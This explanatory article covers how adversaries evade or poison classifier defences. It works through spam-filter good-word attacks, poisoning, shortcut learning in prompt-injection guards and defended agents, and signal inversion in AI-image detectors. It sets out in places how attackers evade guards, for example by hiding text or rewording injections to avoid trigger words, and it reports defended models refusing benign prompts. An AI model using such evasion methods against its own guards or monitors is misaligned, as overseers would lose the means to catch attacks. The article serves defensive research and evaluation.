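# Robustness of classifier defences when an adversary controls the signal the classifier relies on

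## What does it mean for an attacker to control a detector's signal?

A detector, or classifier defence, is a model or rule that labels an input as an attack or as benign so that a system can block the attacks. Spam filters, malware scanners and the classifiers that screen requests to a chatbot are all detectors. Each computes a score from a signal, which is a measurable property of the input such as the words of an email or the metadata of a software package, and blocks the input if the score passes a threshold.

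A detector sorts inputs that people write, and some of those people lose money when it is right. They choose the words of the email or the bytes of the program, so they also largely control the signal the detector relies on. How much this helps them depends on what they can change without breaking the attack and on what they know about the detector. Spam is one of the earliest cases researchers studied, and a simple spam filter is small enough to work through by hand.

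### A filter that adds up word weights

A linear spam filter gives every word a weight, positive if the word is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. The score of a message is the sum of the weights of the words in it:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ is 1 if the message contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter blocks any message scoring above 3. A prize scam contains "prize" (+2.5), "winner" (+2.0), "claim" (+1.5) and "account" (+0.5), and its other words all have zero weight. It scores 6.5, so the filter blocks it.

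Two rates describe how well the filter does at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. For example, suppose three spam messages score 6.5, 4 and 0.5, and three genuine ones score 1, −1 and −2. At a threshold of 3, the true positive rate is two thirds and the false positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0 catches all the spam but raises the false positive rate to one third.

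To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign input. The six messages make nine pairs of one spam and one genuine message, and the spam has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector usually scores benign inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

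### Removing, imitating and reversing the signal

The scammer can start by removing the signal. Rewording the message to avoid "winner" lowers its score from 6.5 to 4.5, which is still too high. Further rewording gets harder, because a prize scam has to mention something like a prize. The scammer can instead alter a word's characters so that a person can still read it but the filter no longer matches it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes an earlier test in which small edits of this kind cut a deep-learning classifier's accuracy on a standard spam collection from 99% to 40%.

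The scammer can instead leave the remaining suspicious words in place and add words common in benign mail. Suppose the filter gives "meeting" −0.6, "attached" −0.5, "Thursday" −0.4 and "regards" −0.3. Adding all four lowers the message's score from 4.5 to 2.7, and it passes. The scam is as harmful as before, since the recipient can ignore the added words. Later researchers call such words shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but don't make a message harmful or harmless.

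The scammer can push the score well below the threshold. A dozen more ordinary words at −0.35 each would bring it down to −1.5, below two of the three genuine messages in the test. If all three spam messages ended up there, the spam would have the higher score in only three of the nine pairs, and the AUROC would fall to 0.33. This is signal inversion, where the signal still carries information but a higher score now suggests that a message is genuine. Moving the threshold would not help, because a threshold low enough to catch spam at −1.5 would also block the genuine messages at 1 and −1.

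Attackers currently use both removal and imitation. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes phishing emails in which attackers break up keywords with characters that the recipient cannot see, and others padded with invisible, irrelevant text. In one Talos example, a little hidden text led a small language model to interpret a phishing email as scheduling a meeting instead of requesting action. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails with hidden harmless text since April, all part of one retail-themed attack. Both companies sell email security, and Barracuda's count of emails it detected is little evidence of how many got past other filters, but it suggests that attackers still find the method worth using.

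### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Asking whether a detector is robust makes sense only with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model's weights.

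The spam filter's attacker wants spam delivered; making the filter block a genuine message would be a different goal. The attacker can change any word, as long as the message still works on the person who reads it. Malware has a similar constraint, because the altered program must still do its damage. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the full list of weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send messages and see what happens to them. An input altered to make a classifier err is called an adversarial example, and the padded prize scam is one.

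An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues treat resistance to such attackers as the most important test of a defence, and tests against attackers unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. They reason that existing attacks were tuned against existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence merely because it is new.

This rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows its design, because designs leak and attackers can often work them out. A defender may keep something small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A spam filter's weights make a poor secret because replacing them means retraining the filter, and every delivered or blocked message reveals a little about them.

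### The good word experiments

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer needs to imitate legitimate mail against two types of realistic filter. Both types add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the sum with a threshold, but they set the weights differently. A naive Bayes filter treats words as if they occurred independently of one another. Each word's weight is the natural logarithm of its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, so a word found in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages would get log 4, or about 1.4. A maximum entropy ("maxent") filter is trained by adjusting all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible.

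Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and maxent classifiers on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. They fixed the false positive rate at 10%, which is high, though they attributed part of it to users' labelling errors. At that rate, maxent missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the more accurate maxent filter, so a single word could provide nearly two thirds of the score reduction needed against maxent.

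An attacker without feedback has to guess which words are good. Random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, probably because spammers had already been adding random words to their messages and the filters had learned this pattern in training. Common English words lowered the score, but the attack needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam worked far better, and 112 were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent. These figures assume the best source text for each filter. Old Reuters news articles gave the best word list against naive Bayes but the worst against maxent, where the attack needed 735 words.

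An attacker with feedback sends test messages and learns from the verdicts which words lower the score. The attacker can use any good words or send more messages to find the best ones. The table shows how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best source text | 112 words | 149 words |
| Feedback, any good words | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262) |
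| Feedback, best words | 29 words (61,982) | 9 words (68,987) |

Maxent did better than naive Bayes on ordinary mail but much worse against an attacker with feedback. Training maxent to keep its weights smaller raised the number of words the attacker needed by 60% to 100%, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Whether 60,000 test messages is a reasonable number depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for getting ten million spam emails delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts.

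The feedback attack is not specific to these two filters. Dalvi and colleagues, who modelled spam filtering as a game in 2004, assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter. In companion work, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can succeed with much less information. Against any linear filter that records only whether words are present, an attacker who sees only the filter's verdicts can find a successful set of changes at most twice as large as the smallest one, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

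Paul Graham, who popularised statistical spam filtering, had objected in 2002 that spammers cannot know which words are most innocent for a given recipient, because these differ from person to person (friends' names, terms from one's job). Lowd and Meek's results do not fully answer this objection, because they trained one filter for all users. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports tests on the kind of filter that individuals train on their own mail. Adding random words got only 0.04% of the modified spam delivered. With feedback, Graham-Cumming found a small set of words that worked, but this took 10,000 messages to a single user, and blocking remote images in emails was enough to cut off the feedback. Personal filters therefore seem to have been harder targets, mostly because attacking them one at a time takes too much effort. The evidence suggests that filters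 serving many users are more vulnerable. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) cites a test by Webb and colleagues on about a million messages, in which four filters were up to 98% accurate on normal email but only 50% to 75% accurate once the spam included portions of legitimate messages.

Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. They padded spam with up to 100 words from lists built using feedback from the filter, stopping as soon as a message got through. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% less spam than before, or 87% less when the list held the best words, and the maxent filter blocked over 99% less in both cases. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack, and sometimes slightly more. Retraining therefore worked well against those word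 lists, but Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary and did not report a new search for words that would get past the retrained filters. They wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### Control of the training data

Retraining also gives the attacker another way to attack the filter. In the attacks described so far, the filter is fixed and the attacker changes only the message being tested. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls these evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker controls part of the training data. A spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail is exposed to both.

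In the worked example, a poisoner might send a flood of obvious spam containing "meeting" and "attached", without caring whether any of it is delivered. The filter blocks the spam and trains on it. If the weight of "meeting" moves from −0.6 to +0.5 and other office words shift in the same way, the filter begins to block genuine office mail, and its owner may well switch it off. Blaine Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could use this type of attack to make a statistical filter unusable. A better-informed attack on one particular email kept it out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

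Poisoning to get spam delivered looks less practical, at least in the form Graham-Cumming tried. He fed a filter junk messages that each contained one invented word, to dilute the weight of every real spam word. The share of spam caught fell from 99.8% to just under 97%, but this took about 340,000 junk messages and let through about 100 spam emails.

### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for an attacker

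Testing a classifier on randomly altered inputs can miss changes that an attacker would find. Suppose a linear filter scores a spam message 5 points above the threshold, and there are 100 words that someone could add or drop, each moving the score by 0.1. An attacker who knows the direction of each change can lower the score by up to 10 points, and needs only 50 of the changes to reach the threshold. If a coin flip decides whether each change raises or lowers the score, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 1 point in either direction. The chance that they add up to a drop of 5 or more is roughly three in ten million.

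A set of n equal changes adds up to n times one change if someone aligns them, but to only about √n times one change if their directions are random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the same reasoning to explain adversarial examples in neural networks, where many tiny aligned changes can together exceed the classifier's margin.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved the corresponding result for linear classifiers. The random noise that such a classifier withstands is larger than the smallest change an attacker can use to flip a label, by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. In an example with 2,500 dimensions, random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the attacker's smallest change before it flipped more than 1% of labels.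 (The square root of 2,500 is 50, but the 1% tolerance lowers the guaranteed factor to 15.) For a linear classifier on real images of handwritten fours and fives, the ratio was about 12.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) later extended the comparison theoretically to nonlinear classifiers. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found in experiments that random changes flipped a label only after many tries, and only when they were much larger than the smallest adversarial change to the same image. The same paper also constructs an exception, in which typical inputs lie so close to the boundary that random noise has the same chance of flipping their labels however many dimensions there are.

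Running more random tests is not a practical way to find the failures an attacker could exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately and may need only one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, therefore does not count resistance to random corruption as evidence of resistance to an adaptive attacker. Nor does it count studies that try one fixed alteration against one fixed defence as such evidence.

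## Why do trained detectors learn shortcuts, and how do attackers use them?

Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on the training examples. The model uses any feature that improves the match, whether or not that feature has anything to do with harm. For example, Lowd and Meek's spam filters gave some words negative weights because those words were common in genuine mail, even though no word makes a message harmless.

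Suppose a company wants to detect prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or other data meant to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It collects 500 injections and 500 ordinary documents. The word "ignore" appears in 450 of the injections and 10 of the ordinary documents (these numbers are again invented). A detector that flags every input containing "ignore" classifies 940 of the 1,000 correctly, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Judging whether a text is meant to take over the model would be more accurate, but it is much harder to learn and could remove only the other 60 errors.

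### Features that predict and features that hold up

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use shape, size or location, and it learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing on data from the same source as the training data cannot show which rule the network learned, because all three rules give the right answers there.

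Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and to combine this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Nobody was trying to fool these models. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, added an attacker to the account. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the value of some feature of input x. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

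E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change δ that the threat model allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature satisfies only the first condition. Ordinary training measures only the first quantity, so it treats robust and non-robust features alike.

In the invented example, let f be +1 if "ignore" is present and −1 otherwise, and let y be +1 for injections. The average of y · f is 0.88. If the attacker can reword every injection to avoid "ignore" but cannot touch the ordinary documents, the average drops to −0.02. (This leaves out a rescaling step in the original definitions.)

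Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features, the tiny patterns that an attacker can flip, also help a classifier on ordinary inputs. They took a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, altered each picture very slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still got 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. In a harsher version, where the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label, accuracy was still 43.7%.

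Shortcuts do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can be constructed that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of model weights. A detector that learned no shortcuts could still have such bugs.

### When a surface feature says more than intent

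Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, apply the idea to defences against prompt injection. Their training set consists of prompts x, each with a label z that is either "benign" or "attack". They write φ(x) for a surface feature, such as the presence of a word, the position of a passage or the topic. They expect a shortcut when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

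Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts, the uncertainty about the label is one bit, and knowing whether "ignore" appears removes about 0.69 bits. Under this condition, the model can fit the training data by rejecting whenever φ is present.

Taken literally, the inequality cannot hold if the labels are correct. A correct label records whether the intent is malicious, so knowing the intent would remove all uncertainty about the label, and no surface feature could remove more. The inequality makes more sense if "intent" means what the model can infer about intent from the text. A weaker condition also seems to be enough, namely that the surface feature predicts the label so well that the model gains little by learning anything else.

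Li and colleagues think that common defence datasets encourage detectors to learn shortcuts. The attacks tend to come late in the prompt and repeat a few phrases, and the datasets lack benign examples that look like attacks. Training therefore barely penalises a model that rejects everything resembling an attack.

### Controlled tests on prompt-injection defences

To test this, Li and colleagues used only benign prompts and tried to change one surface feature at a time. They studied two defences that retrain the language model itself. StruQ trains the model to favour instructions in a designated part of the prompt over text in the data part, and SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. The defended models were Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, both small and open-weight. They also studied five prompt guards, separate classifiers that screen a prompt before the language model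 sees it.

The position experiment put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model failed to answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
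| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The rise from 4% to 90% is the most striking result, but it needs careful interpretation. The researchers counted any response from which they could not extract an answer as a "refusal", including garbled output. In the Llama prompts, the second question was also in the slot that these defences reserve for untrusted data, where declining to act on a question is close to what the models were trained to do. The Mistral prompts had no such slot, so the Mistral rows are better evidence of a position shortcut.

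The undefended figures are also a doubtful baseline because, according to one description of the method, those models received each question alone. Comparing first and second questions within a defended model avoids this problem. So does a further test with five questions per prompt, in which undefended Mistral kept answering while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

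The trigger-word prompts came from NotInject, a collection of benign prompts containing words common in injections. Li and colleagues ran the guards on the 113 prompts with three trigger words each, then on the same prompts with those words removed. The "ordinary prompts" column comes from a separate, larger set of benign requests.

| Prompt guard | Ordinary prompts flagged | Trigger-word prompts flagged | Same prompts, triggers removed |
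|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

In the last two columns, removing the trigger words cut ProtectAIv2's false alarm rate by 30 percentage points, LakeraGuard's by 11 and Deepset's by 1. Trigger words therefore matter a lot for some guards, such as ProtectAIv2, but most of LakeraGuard's false alarms and nearly all of Deepset's must have another cause. The first two columns differ by more, 40 to 50 points for ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard, but they are a less fair comparison because they contain different prompts.

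As a control, Li and colleagues inserted a random technical term of similar length instead of a trigger word. They state that this did not raise refusals, but give no figures. The retrained language models were less sensitive than most of the guards. When used to classify the trigger-word prompts, they mislabelled between 0% and 16% of them as injections.

The evidence for a topic shortcut is the weakest. Average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, the experiment did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the drop could also reflect a general loss of ability. Three of the four averages for defended models also match those from the two-question test to within rounding, although Li and colleagues describe the topic test as using single questions. Some or all of the drop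 may therefore be due to the position effect.

### One shortcut, two kinds of error

For a detector that flags an input whenever φ is present, the two error rates depend entirely on how common the feature is:

true positive rate = share of attacks that contain φ

false positive rate = share of benign inputs that contain φ

The invented detector had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% because "ignore" was in 90% of the training attacks and 2% of the ordinary documents. If attackers learn about the rule and reword their injections so that only 20% still contain the word, the true positive rate falls to 20%. If the company also starts using the detector on programming manuals, 40% of which contain an instruction to ignore some setting or warning, the false positive rate rises to 40%. Although the detector itself has not changed, it would then miss most attacks and block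 many harmless documents.

Moving the threshold does not help much, because the detector has no other information with which to separate a reworded attack from an ordinary document, or a manual from a crude attack. (With the feature now commoner in benign inputs than in attacks, this is also a case of signal inversion.)

An attacker can exploit a shortcut without access to the model's weights. An attacker who knows what typical training attacks look like may be able to guess which features to avoid. With feedback, the attacker can test that guess by changing one feature at a time, much as the good word attacks did.

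### Defended agents that miss more and refuse more

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) looked for both kinds of error in models meant to run as agents, which use tools such as file search or bank transfers to carry out multi-step tasks. Their security test has 289 attacks and 61 benign prompts. The attacks disguise a request as something innocent, encode it to hide the usual words, or embed new instructions in an ordinary-looking task. The benign prompts are technical documentation that legitimately uses words such as "override" and "bypass".

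| Model | Attacks refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 82.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 79.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |

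On Llama-3-8B, both defences made both error rates much worse. The size of the drop in detection is weak evidence about typical attacks, because Li and Zhao selected the prompts to expose failures. They included 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended model complied. They similarly define the benign category as prompts that the undefended model completes and the defended one refuses. They say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often.

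The benign sample is also small, so SecAlign's 15 refusals out of 61 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 37%, even ignoring how the prompts were chosen. The breakdown by content is more informative. StruQ on Llama-3 refused about 70% of the prompts whether or not they concerned security. SecAlign refused only 1 of the 30 general prompts but 14 of the 31 about security, which suggests that it had learned to react to trigger words combined with a security topic.

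Mistral is an exception to the pattern of falling detection. Without a defence it refused only 12.8% of the attacks, so its refusal rate could not fall far, and StruQ raised that rate slightly. False refusals still rose with both defences.

Meta SecAlign, Meta's own version of the defence, is a clearer exception, with a smaller fall in detection and almost no false refusals. Its figures seem to come from a different test, since even one refusal among 61 prompts would give a rate of 1.6%. They are consistent with a separate set of 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts that Li and Zhao describe. When Li and Zhao put the attacks in the slot that Meta SecAlign reserves for untrusted data, it refused 79.6% of them and 3.6% of the benign prompts.

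Li and Zhao still see a shortcut in Meta SecAlign, because plain harmful requests got through 53.4% of the time, while attempts to remove the model's restrictions got through only 2.8% of the time. This gap is some evidence of a shortcut, but a plain harmful request may contain no injected instruction, so a defence against injection might reasonably do less to stop it.

The results by attack type also only partly support the idea that the defences miss attacks because they lack trigger words. Encoded attacks got past StruQ and SecAlign on Llama-3 in 86% and 81% of cases. Attacks with embedded instructions, which often contain typical trigger words, still got through in 68% and 75% of cases. If the defences were mainly matching keywords, they should have caught far more of these.

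The agents also failed in a way that has little to do with trigger words. On 97 harmless tasks, undefended models produced a valid first action about 97% of the time, compared with 23% for models with StruQ and 53% for those with SecAlign. At that point the models had read only their instructions and the task. Li and Zhao attribute these failures to shortcuts as well, but retraining may instead have damaged the models' ability to use tools. Llama-3 with StruQ recovered from most of its bad starts and finished 80.4% of the tasks, while Mistral with SecAlign finished 1%. Meta SecAlign was again an exception, with 94.8% valid first actions and 85.6% of tasks finished.

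### Guards that rarely react to trigger words

*InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced NotInject, found that none of the open-source injection guards it tested classified more than 60% of the benign trigger-word prompts correctly. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better NotInject results for eight guard models of a different kind. With three trigger words per prompt, seven of them wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.5% of the prompts, and the eighth, IBM's Granite, flagged 10.6%. In Li and colleagues' test, PromptGuard2 flagged 11.5% of the three-trigger prompts, and the other four injection guards flagged more than half.

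A likely reason is that these eight guards moderate harmful content such as violence and hate speech. "Ignore" probably predicts very little in their training data, so they would not have learned to treat it as a warning sign. NotInject also contains no attacks, so a guard that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Some versions of ShieldGemma, one of the two models with no false alarms, come close to never flagging anything. Across six benchmarks containing both safe and unsafe examples, the largest version averaged 36 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

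The content guards also rely on shortcuts. WildGuard flagged 2.7% of the three-trigger prompts, but wrongly flagged 23% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about killing a mosquito. Lek and colleagues also kept a safe response fixed and changed only the user's request, from safe to unsafe. The guards were supposed to judge the response, so their verdicts should not have changed. But WildGuard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 31 percentage points, and that of Qwen3Guard, another leading guard, rose by 42. The verdicts of two guards that use separate templates for judging requests and responses hardly changed.

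The other model with no false alarms on NotInject was Lek and colleagues' own LLaDA-Guard, which they designed to avoid shortcuts. Most guards read the text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and compares the two:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

In theory, a label predictor can stop learning once it finds any feature that separates the classes, whereas a model of the whole text has to account for every word. LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1 of the models tested, at 85, and its verdicts rose by only 6 points in the fixed-response test.

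Comparing how probable the text is under each label probably reduces the classifier's reliance on single features, but an attacker can still lower the score by adding text that is much more probable under "safe". Naive Bayes spam filters make the same kind of comparison, and the good word attacks beat them too when the attacker had feedback. The attacks needed more added words against naive Bayes than against maxent, which predicts the label directly.

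### Planting a shortcut in the training data

An attacker who can contribute training data can create a shortcut instead of having to find one that the detector happened to learn. The spam-poisoning attacks of Nelson and colleagues do this with spam that contains words from genuine mail. They need no false labels, because the messages really are spam.

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can include a whole dictionary in the attack emails. Nelson and colleagues used an English word list with 98,568 entries and a list of 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. The second did more damage because it included slang and frequent misspellings. The attack needed few emails, but they were very long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. A defender who looked at message length would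 have a good chance of noticing them.

An attacker who wants to block one particular email can use much shorter messages. A company might send spam containing a competitor's name and products so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

One defence that Nelson and colleagues tried measures how each new email affects the filter. It trains small filters with and without the email, and discards the email if including it makes the filter misjudge many more known messages. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary-attack email and discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against attacks that target a single email, because the damage shows up only on that email, which has not arrived yet.

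Research on images suggests that neural networks will also learn a planted shortcut, even when people cannot see it. In an availability attack, someone adds faint patterns to training images so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful. One motive is to stop companies from training face recognition on people's photos without permission. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) investigated why several different methods for making these patterns all work. They found that the patterns are easy to sort by class. A simple linear model did so with 91.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% on the images themselves.

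They then tested whether this simplicity was enough by generating random patterns that were easy to separate, without using the pictures or any trained model. Generating them took under three seconds, against about an hour for earlier methods on the same ten-class picture set. After training on pictures with these patterns added, a network classified 13.5% of clean test pictures correctly, down from 94.7%, because it had learned the patterns and almost nothing about the pictures.

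An attacker must control nearly all the training data to ruin the whole model this way. With patterns added to 80% of the pictures, test accuracy was still 86.3%, about the same as when the network was trained on the clean 20% alone.

Altering every picture in one class reduced accuracy on clean pictures of that class to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 94.7%. The network had learned to recognise the class by its pattern and failed when the pattern was missing. A detector trained on attacks collected from real use could have a similar weakness, since attackers wrote all the examples in its "attack" class. If those examples shared some easily learned marker, the detector might rely on it, and attackers could then leave it out to avoid detection. Planting such a marker deliberately would be hard where many unrelated attackers contribute to the data, and easier where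 most examples come from one group or one tool.

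## How can a signal come to point the wrong way?

An attacker who leaves out a shortcut feature makes attacks look ordinary. Sometimes the attacks even look safer than ordinary inputs, as the heavily padded spam did in the first worked example. This is called signal inversion, and it makes a detector perform worse than a coin flip. It can happen by accident or by design.

### Why reversing the rule is not enough

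Suppose four benign inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, where a higher score means a more suspicious input. Attacks that score 5 are above all four, so the AUROC is 1. Attacks that score 2.5 are above two of them, so the AUROC is 0.5. Attacks that score 0.5 are above none, so the AUROC is 0. As with the padded spam, moving the threshold would not help in that last case.

When the AUROC is 0, the score still separates the two groups perfectly, so the defender can raise the AUROC to 1 by flagging low scores instead of high ones. This works as long as the attacks keep scoring 0.5. But if the attacker lowered their scores from 5, the attacker can also stop doing so, and the reversed rule then misses the unmodified attacks. An attacker who doesn't know which rule is in use can send half the attacks at a score of 5 and half at 0.5. The AUROC is then 0.5 under either rule, although no attack scores in the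 benign range.

A two-sided rule flags any score below 1 or above 4, so it catches both groups. The attacker now has to land between 1 and 4, which takes more precision than pushing the score as far as it will go, especially for someone who can't see the score. An attack that scores 2.5 still passes. The two-sided rule also catches fewer of the attacks that the original rule was meant for, because a defender willing to flag 1% of benign inputs has to divide that 1% between unusually high and unusually low scores.

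A two-sided score can also invert. Suppose suspicion is the distance from 2.5, the middle of the benign scores. The benign inputs are then 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 away, and an attack that scores exactly 2.5 is 0 away. The AUROC is again 0, because the attack is closer to the middle than any benign input.

### Image detectors that change direction with the noise level

Inversion can happen without anyone attacking the detector. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, audited methods that look for AI-generated images without training a classifier. One of them, based on a method called RIGID, measures how much an image's representation changes when someone adds random noise to the image. A general-purpose vision model, DINOv2, turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), and the score compares the lists with and without noise:

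similarity = cos(f(x), f(x + noise))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The method assumes that real images are more stable, so it treats low similarity as a sign of a fake. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reason for this assumption, which is that vision models trained on real images tend to represent real images more robustly.

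Zhou and Wang used 800 real photos and 100 fakes from each of seven image generators. The table shows the AUROC for each generator at four noise levels. Noise levels are standard deviations, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.851 | 0.446 |
| GLIDE | 0.973 | 0.823 | 0.689 | 0.394 |
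| ADM | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.764 | 0.553 |
| VQDM | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.790 | 0.474 |
| Midjourney | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.341 |
| Wukong | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.371 | 0.169 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.149 |

At the lowest noise level, the score points the right way for every generator. At 0.05 it is inverted for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for Wukong, a related model, and at 0.30 it is inverted for six of the seven generators. Some of the figures near 0.5 are uncertain because, with 100 fakes per generator, the standard error is roughly 0.03. Wukong's 0.444 is only about two standard errors below chance, and Stable Diffusion's 0.534 is indistinguishable from chance. At 0.30 the inversion is clear for Stable Diffusion, Wukong, Midjourney and GLIDE, but BigGAN and VQDM are within two standard errors of chance.

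Stable Diffusion images really do change less than real photos when noise is added, so a sign error in the code doesn't explain their AUROC below 0.5. At noise level 0.05, real photos had an average similarity of 0.947, compared with 0.957 for Stable Diffusion images and 0.811 for BigGAN images. At 0.30, the average fell to 0.389 for real photos but only to 0.650 for Stable Diffusion images. A sign error would also have flipped the results for every generator. Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion produces locally smooth images whose representations survive noise better than those of photos, but they say their measurements don't prove this.

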